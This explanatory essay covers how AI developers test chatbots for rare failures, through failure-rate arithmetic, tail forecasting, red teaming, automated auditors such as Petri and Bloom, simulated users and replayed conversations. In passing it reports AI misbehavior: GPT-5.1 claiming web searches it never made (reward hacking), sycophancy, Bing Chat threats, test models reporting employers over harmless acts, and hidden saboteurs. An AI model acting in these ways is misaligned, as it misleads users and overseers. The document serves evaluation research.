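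Any developer could have predicted that a chatbot trained on users' approval might flatter them, but flattery is harder to measure than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count once someone thinks to look for them. Deciding how much praise is too much requires judgment, and the published tests still differ on it. OpenAI has a better excuse for GPT-5.1, where it failed to predict a strange and mostly harmless habit. With GPT-4o, it already had a written rule against flattery and a team of testers who thought the model felt wrong.

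## Rare failures and the number of conversations

ChatGPT's flattery and its mentions of goblins were common enough for users to notice. Other faults are so rare that a careful team can test for weeks without seeing one, yet they can still occur every day across all the conversations people have with the released chatbot. A test that finds no faults is more reassuring the more conversations it includes and the more closely they resemble those the public will have.

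### The chance of seeing a rare failure

If every conversation has the same probability p of going wrong and no conversation affects another, the chance that a single conversation goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a chatbot fails in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of revealing the fault. Once a million users have each had one conversation, the expected number of failures is ten, and the chance that there have been none is about 1 in 22,000. This table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure for several failure rates and test sizes:

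| Conversations in the test | Fails 1 in 1,000 | Fails 1 in 100,000 | Fails 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 10% |

Testers need about 3/p conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure at least once, where p is the probability that it occurs in any one conversation. For a failure that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, they need about 300,000.

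The same arithmetic limits what a clean test result can prove. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a complication they have not seen in n operations could still have a true rate as high as 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. By that rule, zero failures in 1,000 test conversations still allows a true rate of about 0.3 percent, because a chatbot with that rate would pass the test about one time in 20. After release, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million conversations. Even with a larger test, Williams and colleagues, who replayed real ChatGPT conversations, reported that they could detect a new kind of misbehavior only if its rate was at least about 0.003 percent, which is the rate the rule gives for 100,000 conversations without a failure.

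Measuring how often a rare failure happens takes many more conversations than seeing it once. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it takes about 10 million samples to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. Those samples would contain about 100 failures, give or take 10.

Someone also has to judge the conversations. At one minute each, a person would need 5,000 hours to read 300,000 of them. Developers therefore use other models as graders, but these make mistakes too. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good conversations would raise about 300 false alarms in this sample, which contains only about three real failures.

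Even very rare failures matter when a chatbot is widely used. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example, in a footnote, of a model that gets a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each harmfully. It would produce one harmful answer a day on average, although more than a third of days would have none.

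### Failures that short tests never show

This assumes that the failure rate is the same in testing and in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the usual reliability calculations treat tasks as independent, but the messages in a long conversation depend on one another.

Suppose a chatbot never misbehaves in short conversations but does so in one of every ten that reach 50 messages. If 1 percent of conversations get that long, about the share in Bing Chat, the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and a million conversations will contain about 1,000 failures. A test of 100,000 short conversations will find none, so the 3/n rule will give 0.003 percent as the highest plausible rate, when the real rate is about 33 times that.

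The rule gave the right limit for short conversations, but that limit does not apply to longer ones. Thirty test conversations of 50 messages each would have had a 96 percent chance of exposing the fault.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews embarrassed the company within days of its wide release, despite a large public trial. The feature places a summary, written by a version of Google's Gemini model, above the ordinary search results. According to Google's May 2024 launch announcement, *Generative AI in Search*, people had already used it billions of times in Search Labs, a trial for people who signed up. Google expected hundreds of millions of people to have it that week.

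Users soon shared screenshots of absurd results. One overview treated "How many rocks should I eat?" as a serious question, and another recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza. Google said in *AI Overviews*, a post about the episode, that practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread. Few web pages discussed the question. One that did was a satirical article that a geological software provider had republished on its website. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

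Before the launch, Google used red teams, evaluated the feature on samples of typical queries and tried it on a portion of real search traffic. A sample of typical queries will almost never include a question that people don't normally ask. The billions of uses in Search Labs probably lacked such questions too, because people there were also searching for things they wanted to know. After the launch, some people typed nonsense to see what would happen, and Google suspected they were trying to produce errors.

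Testers could hardly have guessed the rock question, but they could have found the underlying weakness by starting from the web pages. They could have collected 500 satirical articles, written a question that each one would appear to answer, and checked whether the overview presented the satire as fact. Google already knew that some questions have few good sources, and said that its other search features had the same problem. Its fixes also addressed whole categories of queries and sources. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries and limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead people.

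The rock question also shows that a failure can become more common without any change to the product. The fault was rare while hardly anyone asked the question, but once the screenshots were popular, many people presumably typed it in to see the answer for themselves.

Google said it had found content policy violations, such as harmful or obscene overviews, on fewer than 1 in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. At a rate of 1 in 7 million, a test of 1 million queries would have a 13 percent chance of including at least one violation, and testers would need about 21 million queries to raise that chance to 95 percent.

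Converting this rate into a daily count requires figures from other sources. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day. Tom's Guide's *It looks like Google is backpedalling on AI Overviews in Search results* cites an outside estimate that overviews appeared on 27 percent of searches at launch and 11 percent soon afterwards. Combined with the rate, these figures imply up to about 500 violations a day at launch and up to about 200 soon afterwards.

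That is only a rough guide, partly because it combines a search volume reported in 2026 with shares from 2024. Google could also count only the violations it found, and it counted each distinct query once, however many people typed it, so the rate greatly understates how many people would see a violation on a popular query.

Wrong answers are far more common than policy violations. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an analysis of 4,326 searches by the start-up Oumi for The New York Times. The overviews were correct 85 percent of the time with Gemini 2 and 91 percent with Gemini 3. Google said the study had "serious holes". But if the error rate is anywhere near 9 percent, Google would almost certainly find an error by testing only 50 factual questions.

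### Prompts that nearly fail

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 can come from one prompt that fails every time but that only one user in 100,000 sends, which is roughly what happened with the rocks. It can also come from every prompt failing once in a while, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Testers can look for a rare prompt by trying more varied prompts, and for an occasional bad answer by sending the same prompts again.

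Repeating a request can reveal harmful answers that a single try misses. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, it answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

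In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this variation to predict failures that a test had not yet shown. For each test prompt, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer from the model shows a given behavior. Suppose a model refuses two forbidden requests, but would comply with one of them once in 50 tries and with the other once in 5 million. A test that records one answer to each will score them the same. Measuring their elicitation probabilities shows a developer that the first request is far more likely to cause a failure, even though the model refused both in the test.

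Jones and colleagues then looked at how quickly the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth most dangerous prompt has a probability of 10^−4 and the most dangerous has 10^−3. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, or by a quarter, between the 1-in-100 prompt and the 1-in-1,000 prompt. The method assumes that it will shrink by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in prompts. A 1-in-10,000 prompt would then have an exponent of 2.25, or a probability of about 0.6 percent, and a 1-in-100,000 prompt would have an exponent of 1.69, or about 2 percent. If users send 100,000 such prompts, the developer should expect the worst of them to succeed about once in 50 tries, compared with once in 1,000 for the worst prompt in the test.

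The researchers convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and define S(ψ) as the share of prompts that score higher than ψ. They assume that the highest scores follow a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the number of prompts they expect after release.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large or very small values, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample tends toward one of three kinds of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that would produce such a line. The researchers chose it partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so they had to check by experiment whether it fits.

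The line gives forecasts of the highest elicitation probability, the share of prompts above some danger level, and the chance that at least one answer goes wrong if the model answers every prompt once. That chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the formula from the start of this section with a separate probability for each prompt. It can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous.

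### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological materials and had a version of Claude write 100,000 requests for each. They measured how likely four Anthropic models were to answer with one particular harmful sentence. They then used a small part of the data to make forecasts, which they compared with the rest.

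Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the probability for the most dangerous of 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the truth. In the wider set of comparisons, which included tests of only 100 requests, 72 percent were. The average error in that set was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average error in absolute terms was less than 2 percentage points.

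For safety, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate because it gives developers false confidence. The method underestimated the highest probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler baseline that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts. That curve mostly describes ordinary prompts, and the most dangerous ones don't follow the same pattern.

The probability of one exact sentence is quick to calculate, but it is an artificial measure because a model can give the same harmful information in many different words. So in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a telltale word. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when they assumed that no later prompt would be worse than the worst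 one in the test.

In another experiment, which involved no hostile users, the researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and forecast the probability that the model would choose the bad option under the worst system prompt. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline method, but the two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged over groups of questions. The experiment is relevant to companies that let customers write their own system prompts, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open conversation.

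The forecasts were less useful for planning a red team's work. Jones and colleagues used them to choose whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Their choice was correct 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the more common answer. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, it was correct 79 percent of the time.

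### What the forecasts cannot cover

A developer has to name a behavior before forecasting it, because an elicitation probability is the chance that a prompt produces a specific behavior. Before GPT-5.1, nobody would have thought to forecast mentions of goblins. Bing Chat's declarations of love would have needed their own forecast, separate from any for dangerous instructions.

Test prompts and real prompts must also come from the same distribution. A forecast from 1,000 opening messages can predict the worst of a million opening messages, but not what happens after two hours of conversation. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of prompts, not the kind. They suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for new models. They tested forecasts for at most about a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts,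 and a popular chatbot may need forecasts for a larger increase.

Forecasts may be wrong even when the test prompts follow the same distribution as real ones. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, whereas Jones and colleagues had mostly found overestimates using generated prompts.

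Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors partly to the shape of the tail, which may bend away from a straight line, and partly to rare kinds of prompt that the test leaves out. To illustrate the second problem, they built a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. By the formula above, a test set of 44 prompts has only about a 13 percent chance of containing one, while the 891 prompts that represented real use usually contained at least one. Both sets came from the same source, but the ten highest scores in the test usually came from milder prompts, so the line did not account for the optimized ones. If a model's responses to common prompts reveal little about its responses to rare ones, no method based only on the common ones can make a good forecast.

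Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold and also made leaks less likely. The largest model they trained had 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

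### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

A red team can find a rare failure quickly by searching for one. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that such a search does not measure how likely the failure is under an ordinary mix of prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction and separates estimating the probability of a particular rare event from forecasting how risk grows with use. Several recent methods search for failures and then correct the count to account for the search.

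Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers by altering its internal activity to make those answers more common. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, and it reduces the main drawback of Jones and colleagues' approach, which is having to sample each prompt many times. It requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outside testers do not.

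Because these estimates take less computation, Angell and colleagues could study the effect of wording. They had another model rewrite each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective. In one case, rewording raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A tester who tries only one wording of each request may therefore get a very misleading result, and asking a model for a couple of dozen rewordings is an easy precaution.

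Kim and colleagues made use of the tendency of failures to cluster. They changed the names and numbers in school math problems to create about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, the fraction 2/7 appeared in about 82 percent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. By concentrating on values that had already caused failures and correcting for this afterwards, they needed up to 156 times fewer samples. Conversations are harder to search this way because they have no short list of values to vary and usually no answer key.

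Eshra and colleagues' method needs only a model's replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. It reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For example, if 1 reply in 10 exceeds some length, and 1 in 10 of those exceeds a greater length, then 1 in 100 exceeds the greater length. Each stage starts from the prompts that produced the longest replies in the previous stage. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry, where researchers also study events too rare to wait for.

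Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote extremely long replies. The method works well for length because testers can tell when a reply is getting closer to the limit. It would be harder to apply to threats or declarations of love, because testers would need a graded measure of how close an ordinary reply comes to one. Also, a program assembled the prompts from pieces of text, so they were not messages from users. The researchers therefore describe their probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often people will see the behavior.

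## Finding failures with longer and more varied test conversations

Forecasts cover only the kinds of conversation in a test, so testers have to add the missing kinds. They can hold long, varied conversations themselves or have a language model play the user, without scripting every message.

### What human red teams do

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team starts with the harm a product could do where people will use it, then works backwards to the ways someone could cause that harm. The same model may be fairly safe as a writing assistant and much riskier when it summarizes patients' records.

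For each operation, the team decides whom to imitate, such as a scammer or an ordinary person who means no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to produce it. Most safety researchers still assume an attacker, and Microsoft did the same in much of its account of testing Bing Chat.

In some recent operations, team members played distressed users in conversations that ran over several messages. One user had lost a loved one, one wanted mental health advice, and one intended to harm themselves. Microsoft was also writing guidelines for these tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines cover how to set up the situation, which replies are acceptable and how badly a poor reply could affect the user. A tester with such guidelines might well have told GPT-4o about stopping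 medication.

The team automates part of this work with PyRIT, a free Microsoft tool that can rewrite a prompt in many ways, carry out attacks over several messages and score the replies. It can also run enough tests to estimate how often a failure occurs. Bullwinkel and colleagues say people still have to decide which risks matter, define new kinds of harm, judge answers in specialist fields such as medicine and ask, "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?" A program looking for hate speech would not have flagged Bing Chat's declarations of love, but most human readers would have flagged the first one.

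Bullwinkel and colleagues base these conclusions on experience and do not compare how many faults people and programs found. The main drawback of relying on people is that they are slow. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked its employees to spend at least an hour exploring the models and report anything surprising. That minimum was half the length of Roose's conversation with Bing Chat. Employees filed more than 100 formal reports, including some about sycophancy, but none raised a major new concern about the models' alignment. Anthropic found this only weakly reassuring, and only about ordinary use in work like its own.

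### How an automated audit works

Writing the user's messages in advance could save time, but they stop making sense as soon as the chatbot gives an unexpected answer. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) gives the example of a scripted "yes" or "that one" after the chatbot has asked a different question from the one the developer expected. *SimulatorArena* (2025) describes conversations with pre-written user messages as unnatural and shallow. To avoid these problems, developers use a second model to play the user and respond to whatever the chatbot writes.

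In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that tests chatbots this way. It uses three models: an auditor that plays the user, a target that is the model under test, and a judge that scores the conversation. An audit has five steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description in plain language of a situation or behavior to explore.
2. The auditor makes a plan, invents a user and writes a system prompt for the target.
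3. The auditor sends a message, reads the target's reply and chooses the next message. It can also make up the results of tools, such as a web search.
4. If the conversation isn't getting anywhere, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
5. The judge scores the finished transcript, and a researcher reads the most worrying ones.

The current version of Petri, documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seeds, including one about sycophancy toward a user in a manic episode. From a single paragraph, the auditor creates the user, holds the conversation and rolls it back when the target resists. Conversations can last up to 30 turns by default. The judge can score 38 qualities from 1 to 10 and must cite specific messages to justify each score.

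Backing up makes the search for a fault more efficient, but the results don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter the fault. A companion tool, Bloom, measures how often a single behavior occurs in test conversations. A model writes many scenarios from a researcher's description of the behavior (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). Another model then plays the user in each scenario without backing up, and a judge counts the conversations in which the behavior is clearly present. The resulting rate applies to those scenarios, not to public use.

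Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure four behaviors in 16 models, including sycophancy toward deluded users. To check that Bloom worked, they gave models secret instructions to behave in ten odd ways and compared them with ordinary copies. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary copy did about as often.

Petri's first public test covered 14 models and used 111 seeds. GPT-4o was among the four models with the worst overall scores for misaligned behavior, at about 0.42 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, about 0.15, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic cautioned that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which made the comparison less certain.

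Several models also tried to report their employers for wrongdoing when the tests had them play assistants at fictional companies. In follow-up tests, they sometimes did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that the models were following familiar story patterns, much as some writers had thought Bing Chat was drawing on science fiction.

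Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made the test conversations more varied by adding 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Two models took turns as auditor, which gave 362 conversations for each target, and three judges scored every conversation. Petri 2.0 can also check each of the auditor's messages and have the auditor rewrite any that seem unrealistic, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

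According to Anthropic, the third version of Petri has an add-on that runs the tests with a product's real system prompt. This would help with faults like Grok's, which depended on the public version's exact instructions. Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral. This is sensible, since Anthropic's own model came first in the test.

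### Two copies of Claude left to talk

Anthropic used a similar auditor on Claude Opus 4 before Petri existed. Staff wrote 207 instructions for the auditor, according to the model's system card, a public report on how the company tested it. Most conversations ran to 32 turns, but some ran to 100. The longer ones showed little additional behavior that worried Anthropic, but they often turned unexpectedly to spirituality and gratitude.

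The same behavior appeared in a separate experiment, in which Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 with almost no instructions beyond remarks such as "You have complete freedom." It analyzed 200 of these 30-turn conversations. In at least 90 percent, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations were about cosmic unity or a collective consciousness. Many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or empty space meant as silence. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

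Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that conversations tend to drift into from many starting points. The company had not trained the model to behave this way or expected such a strong effect, although it cited posts by people who had seen something similar in other Claude models.

When Anthropic let the copies end a conversation at any point, they usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed philosophy and thanked each other but had not reached the spiritual stage, so a tester who stopped there would have missed it.

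This probably happened because each reply became part of the input for the next, as in Bing Chat. When two copies of a model talk, a tendency they share can grow because no person is there to change the subject. The experiment is therefore useful for finding such a tendency, but it gives a poor estimate of how often users will see it.

In Anthropic's audits, about 13 percent of conversations reached the blissful state within 50 turns even when the auditor gave the target a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. But the auditor was also a language model and may have encouraged the behavior. A person who wanted practical help would probably have objected to it.

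Repeating the experiment on new models can show changes that nobody thought to look for, because testers don't have to specify a behavior beforehand. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of later tests with the same number and length of conversations, reports that consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, in about 72 percent of conversations. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the most common topic was the conversation itself, in about half. The test is also small, with only about 6,000 messages in each set of 200 conversations.

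### Instructions that might have exposed Bing Chat

Microsoft could have tried a simple automated audit on Bing Chat in late 2022. It already had GPT-4, which could have played the user, and by April 2023 it was using a program to do this. The table lists four instructions that would have created situations like those in which Bing Chat later misbehaved.

| Instruction to the simulated user | Behavior it might have exposed | Hindsight needed |
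|---|---|---|
| Ask factual questions and politely insist when an answer is wrong | The argument about *Avatar* | None |
| Spend an evening asking the chatbot about itself, and keep going if it becomes strange | The declarations of love | Very little |
| Lose your temper and threaten to report the chatbot | The insults to Gupta | None |
| Ask the chatbot to look up articles about its leaked instructions and its mistakes | The threats to von Hagen and O'Brien | A good deal |

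The first and third instructions describe situations that every company with customers faces. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with 850 simulated users, some of them abusive. In a published example, the model stayed polite when the user called it stupid and worthless, then ended the conversation.

The second instruction is nearly as easy to think of, since Microsoft knew from XiaoIce that people turn to chatbots for company. Roose's question about a "shadow self" was harder to predict, but the instruction doesn't depend on predicting it. The test needs to continue after the first odd reply. Bloom, for example, ends a conversation once it has produced the target behavior, so it might record one odd reply and miss the dozens that would follow.

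For the fourth instruction, an auditor that can make up search results could have written the missing articles in seconds, but someone would still have had to think to ask for them.

The judge would also have had to detect the failure, and a declaration of love fit none of the categories Microsoft was measuring. The judge for Claude Opus 4 scored emotional manipulation, bizarre behavior and departures from the model's intended character, and any of these scores would probably have caught the declaration. Microsoft could have added a simpler question, such as whether the reply sounded like a search assistant, without knowing what Bing Chat would later say.

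### How simulated users differ from people

The instructions would have worked only if the simulated user had followed them realistically. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly agreed or disagreed with the user, had a language model write the user's next message, and compared it with the person's actual reply. People who replied pushed back 20.5 percent of the time after the assistant disagreed with them and 8.2 percent after it agreed. A simulated user based on a GPT-6 model pushed back 27.1 percent of the time in both cases.

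This simulated user reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant wrongly disagreed, the simulated user pushed back 49 percent of the time, about twice as often as people did. It would therefore have pushed back enough to sustain the argument about *Avatar*, in which Bing Chat had the year wrong.

The simulated user would have done much worse in a test of GPT-4o's flattery. When the assistant agreed with a mistaken claim, the simulated user objected 58 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for people. Sometimes it corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. A person who thinks they have had a spiritual awakening is unlikely to argue with a chatbot that congratulates them. A simulated user that argues interrupts the exchange the test was meant to produce, which may make the chatbot look safer than it is.

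Huang told the simulated user to rely only on knowledge the real user had shown. It then objected 41 percent of the time when the chatbot agreed with a mistaken claim, down from 57 percent but still far above the human rate. Simulated users based on two larger Claude models responded to disagreement more like people do, but they pushed back far too often overall. Language models did all the labeling, and two of them agreed only moderately about which claims were correct, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

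In other studies, simulated users were too easy to please. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks. The simulated users generally praised the chatbot more and volunteered more information about themselves. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when playing an unspecified person and about 2,100 when playing a detailed character.

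Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the place of simulated customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The 31 simulated users tested were generally too cooperative, which created what the researchers call an "easy mode" for chatbots. When the chatbot made a mistake, the simulated users tended to quietly try another approach, whereas a person would have complained.

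These results seem to conflict with Huang's, but the situations were different. Huang chose conversations in which the user had already stated an opinion, which gives a well-informed model something to correct. Zhou and colleagues gave their customers errands, which a cooperative model carries out. Developers therefore can't correct for unrealistic users by assuming they are always too gentle or always too argumentative.

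Results can also change with the model that plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a customer-service chatbot, changing only the simulated customer, and its success rate ranged from 67 to 76 percent. They then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the chatbot had succeeded in 60 percent of simulated runs, it succeeded 39 percent of the time with Americans. On the hardest tasks, where it had failed in every simulated run, it succeeded 31 percent of the time. Part of that difference was to be expected, because the researchers had sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, and extreme results tend to be less extreme the next time.

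The simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The chatbot succeeded 51 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39 percent of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were closer to the first group's. Testing with one kind of simulated user can miss a fault that affects only some people.

Training the simulated user on messages from real people helps in some settings. Liu and colleagues found that UserLM, a model trained this way, behaved more like real users than other simulated users did. But UserLM had an advantage because its training data and some of the test conversations both came from WildChat. In the customer-service tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave a version of UserLM 62 out of 100 for realism, while the best simulated user scored 76 and people compared with one another scored about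 93.

Before relying on simulated users, a developer should check them against its own customers, as *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* recommends. Microsoft could have used conversations from its earlier chatbot trials in India for this check.

There is also evidence that unrealistic simulated users can be useful. *MirrorBench* (2026) reports that simulated users in SimulatorArena ranked assistants much as people did in math tutoring and document writing. But a simulated student that never loses patience can still identify the better tutor, so good rankings don't mean that the simulation will find rare failures. Unrealistic users are a bigger problem when a test finds no failures than when it finds one. If a chatbot threatens a simulated user who is slightly too polite, the developer has still learned that it can make threats.

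### What judges and scenarios leave out

Model judges are fairly good at recognizing behavior that a researcher has described to them. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched theirs most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the same ranking. The researchers had improved the judge's instructions partly by studying the Claude models' mistakes, which put non-Claude judges at a disadvantage.

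A high correlation doesn't show that a judge would catch a fault its instructions don't mention. A judge that scores bizarre behavior might flag a whole conversation about goblins but would have no reason to flag one goblin in a metaphor. In an Anthropic experiment with three models that were secretly saboteurs, the automated auditor exposed only one, and a person who read some of the transcripts supplied the evidence against the other two.

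Average scores also depend on the choice of seeds. In Petri's first public test, every model's average score for sycophancy was below about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can flatter heavily and still have a low average if few seeds give it a reason to flatter the user. If only 5 of the 111 seeds did, a model that flattered as much as possible in all five would average just 0.045. Anthropic calls the mix of scenarios largely arbitrary and says that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

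The choice of auditor, the model that plays the user, also affects the result. One of the odd behaviors Gupta and colleagues planted was called "increasing pep". When GPT-5 was the auditor, the peppy model scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary one on a 10-point scale. With other auditors, the difference was about 6 points. A developer that used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the trait was barely present.

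Anthropic advises people who write seeds to brainstorm widely, include situations that seem implausible, and study real incidents. Incidents are a good source, but studying them mostly produces seeds for failures that have already happened. For example, the seed about a user in a manic episode would have been most valuable before April 2025.

Making the scenarios more realistic can also make faults harder to find. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic placed opportunities for misbehavior later in the conversation and surrounded them with ordinary material. Some models then overlooked or ignored the opportunities and did nothing wrong. Real conversations also contain long stretches with no such opportunities, so a more realistic test may need many more conversations to expose the same fault.

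## Replaying real conversations with a model before its release

A developer whose product is already in use can avoid many of the problems of simulated users by testing a new model on real users' messages. OpenAI uses a method called deployment simulation, which takes past conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

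The model's replies to replayed conversations can reveal faults nobody was looking for. The developer can also use them to forecast how often known faults will occur after release, then check that forecast against the rate in real use. Most test scores can't be checked this way because they aren't specific predictions about public use.

### One conversation, replayed

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for advice on renting a van, and the current model gives some. The user then writes that the van costs $68 a day plus 14 cents a mile, and asks for the total for a three-day, 230-mile trip. The current model answers $236.20, and the user says thanks.

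To replay this conversation, the developer's software removes the details that identify the user and keeps everything through the question about the total. It discards the current model's answer and the user's thanks. The new model reads what is left, including the current model's advice about vans, and writes its own answer. Suppose it enters the calculation into its web browsing tool, gets $236.20 and tells the user that it found the price online. The total is correct, but the model didn't look up a price.

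The developer repeats this with 200,000 randomly chosen conversations, then has another model audit the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. If the audit finds the false claim about a search, the developer adds it to its list of faults and writes instructions for a grader, a model that marks each reply as having the fault or not. If the grader marks 40 of the 200,000 replies as having the fault, the developer forecasts a rate of 20 per 100,000 replies.

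After the release, the developer runs the same grader on the new model's real replies. If the forecast was 20 faults per 100,000 replies and the grader finds 25, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.25. The developer needs to keep the grader's instructions the same, because a stricter grader would make the model appear to have become worse.

The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, so the method doesn't show how the user would have responded to that reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

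### Calculator hacking

The van example illustrates a real fault in GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The model sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior measured in these releases.

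Williams and colleagues attribute calculator hacking to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a reward without doing what the developer meant to encourage. They do not identify the reward, but training could have this effect if it favored answers that use the web because searching usually makes answers more accurate. Typing a sum into the browser would also count as using the web, so the model could earn the reward even when there was nothing to look up. OpenAI's reward for playfulness, which led to the goblins, had a similar flaw.

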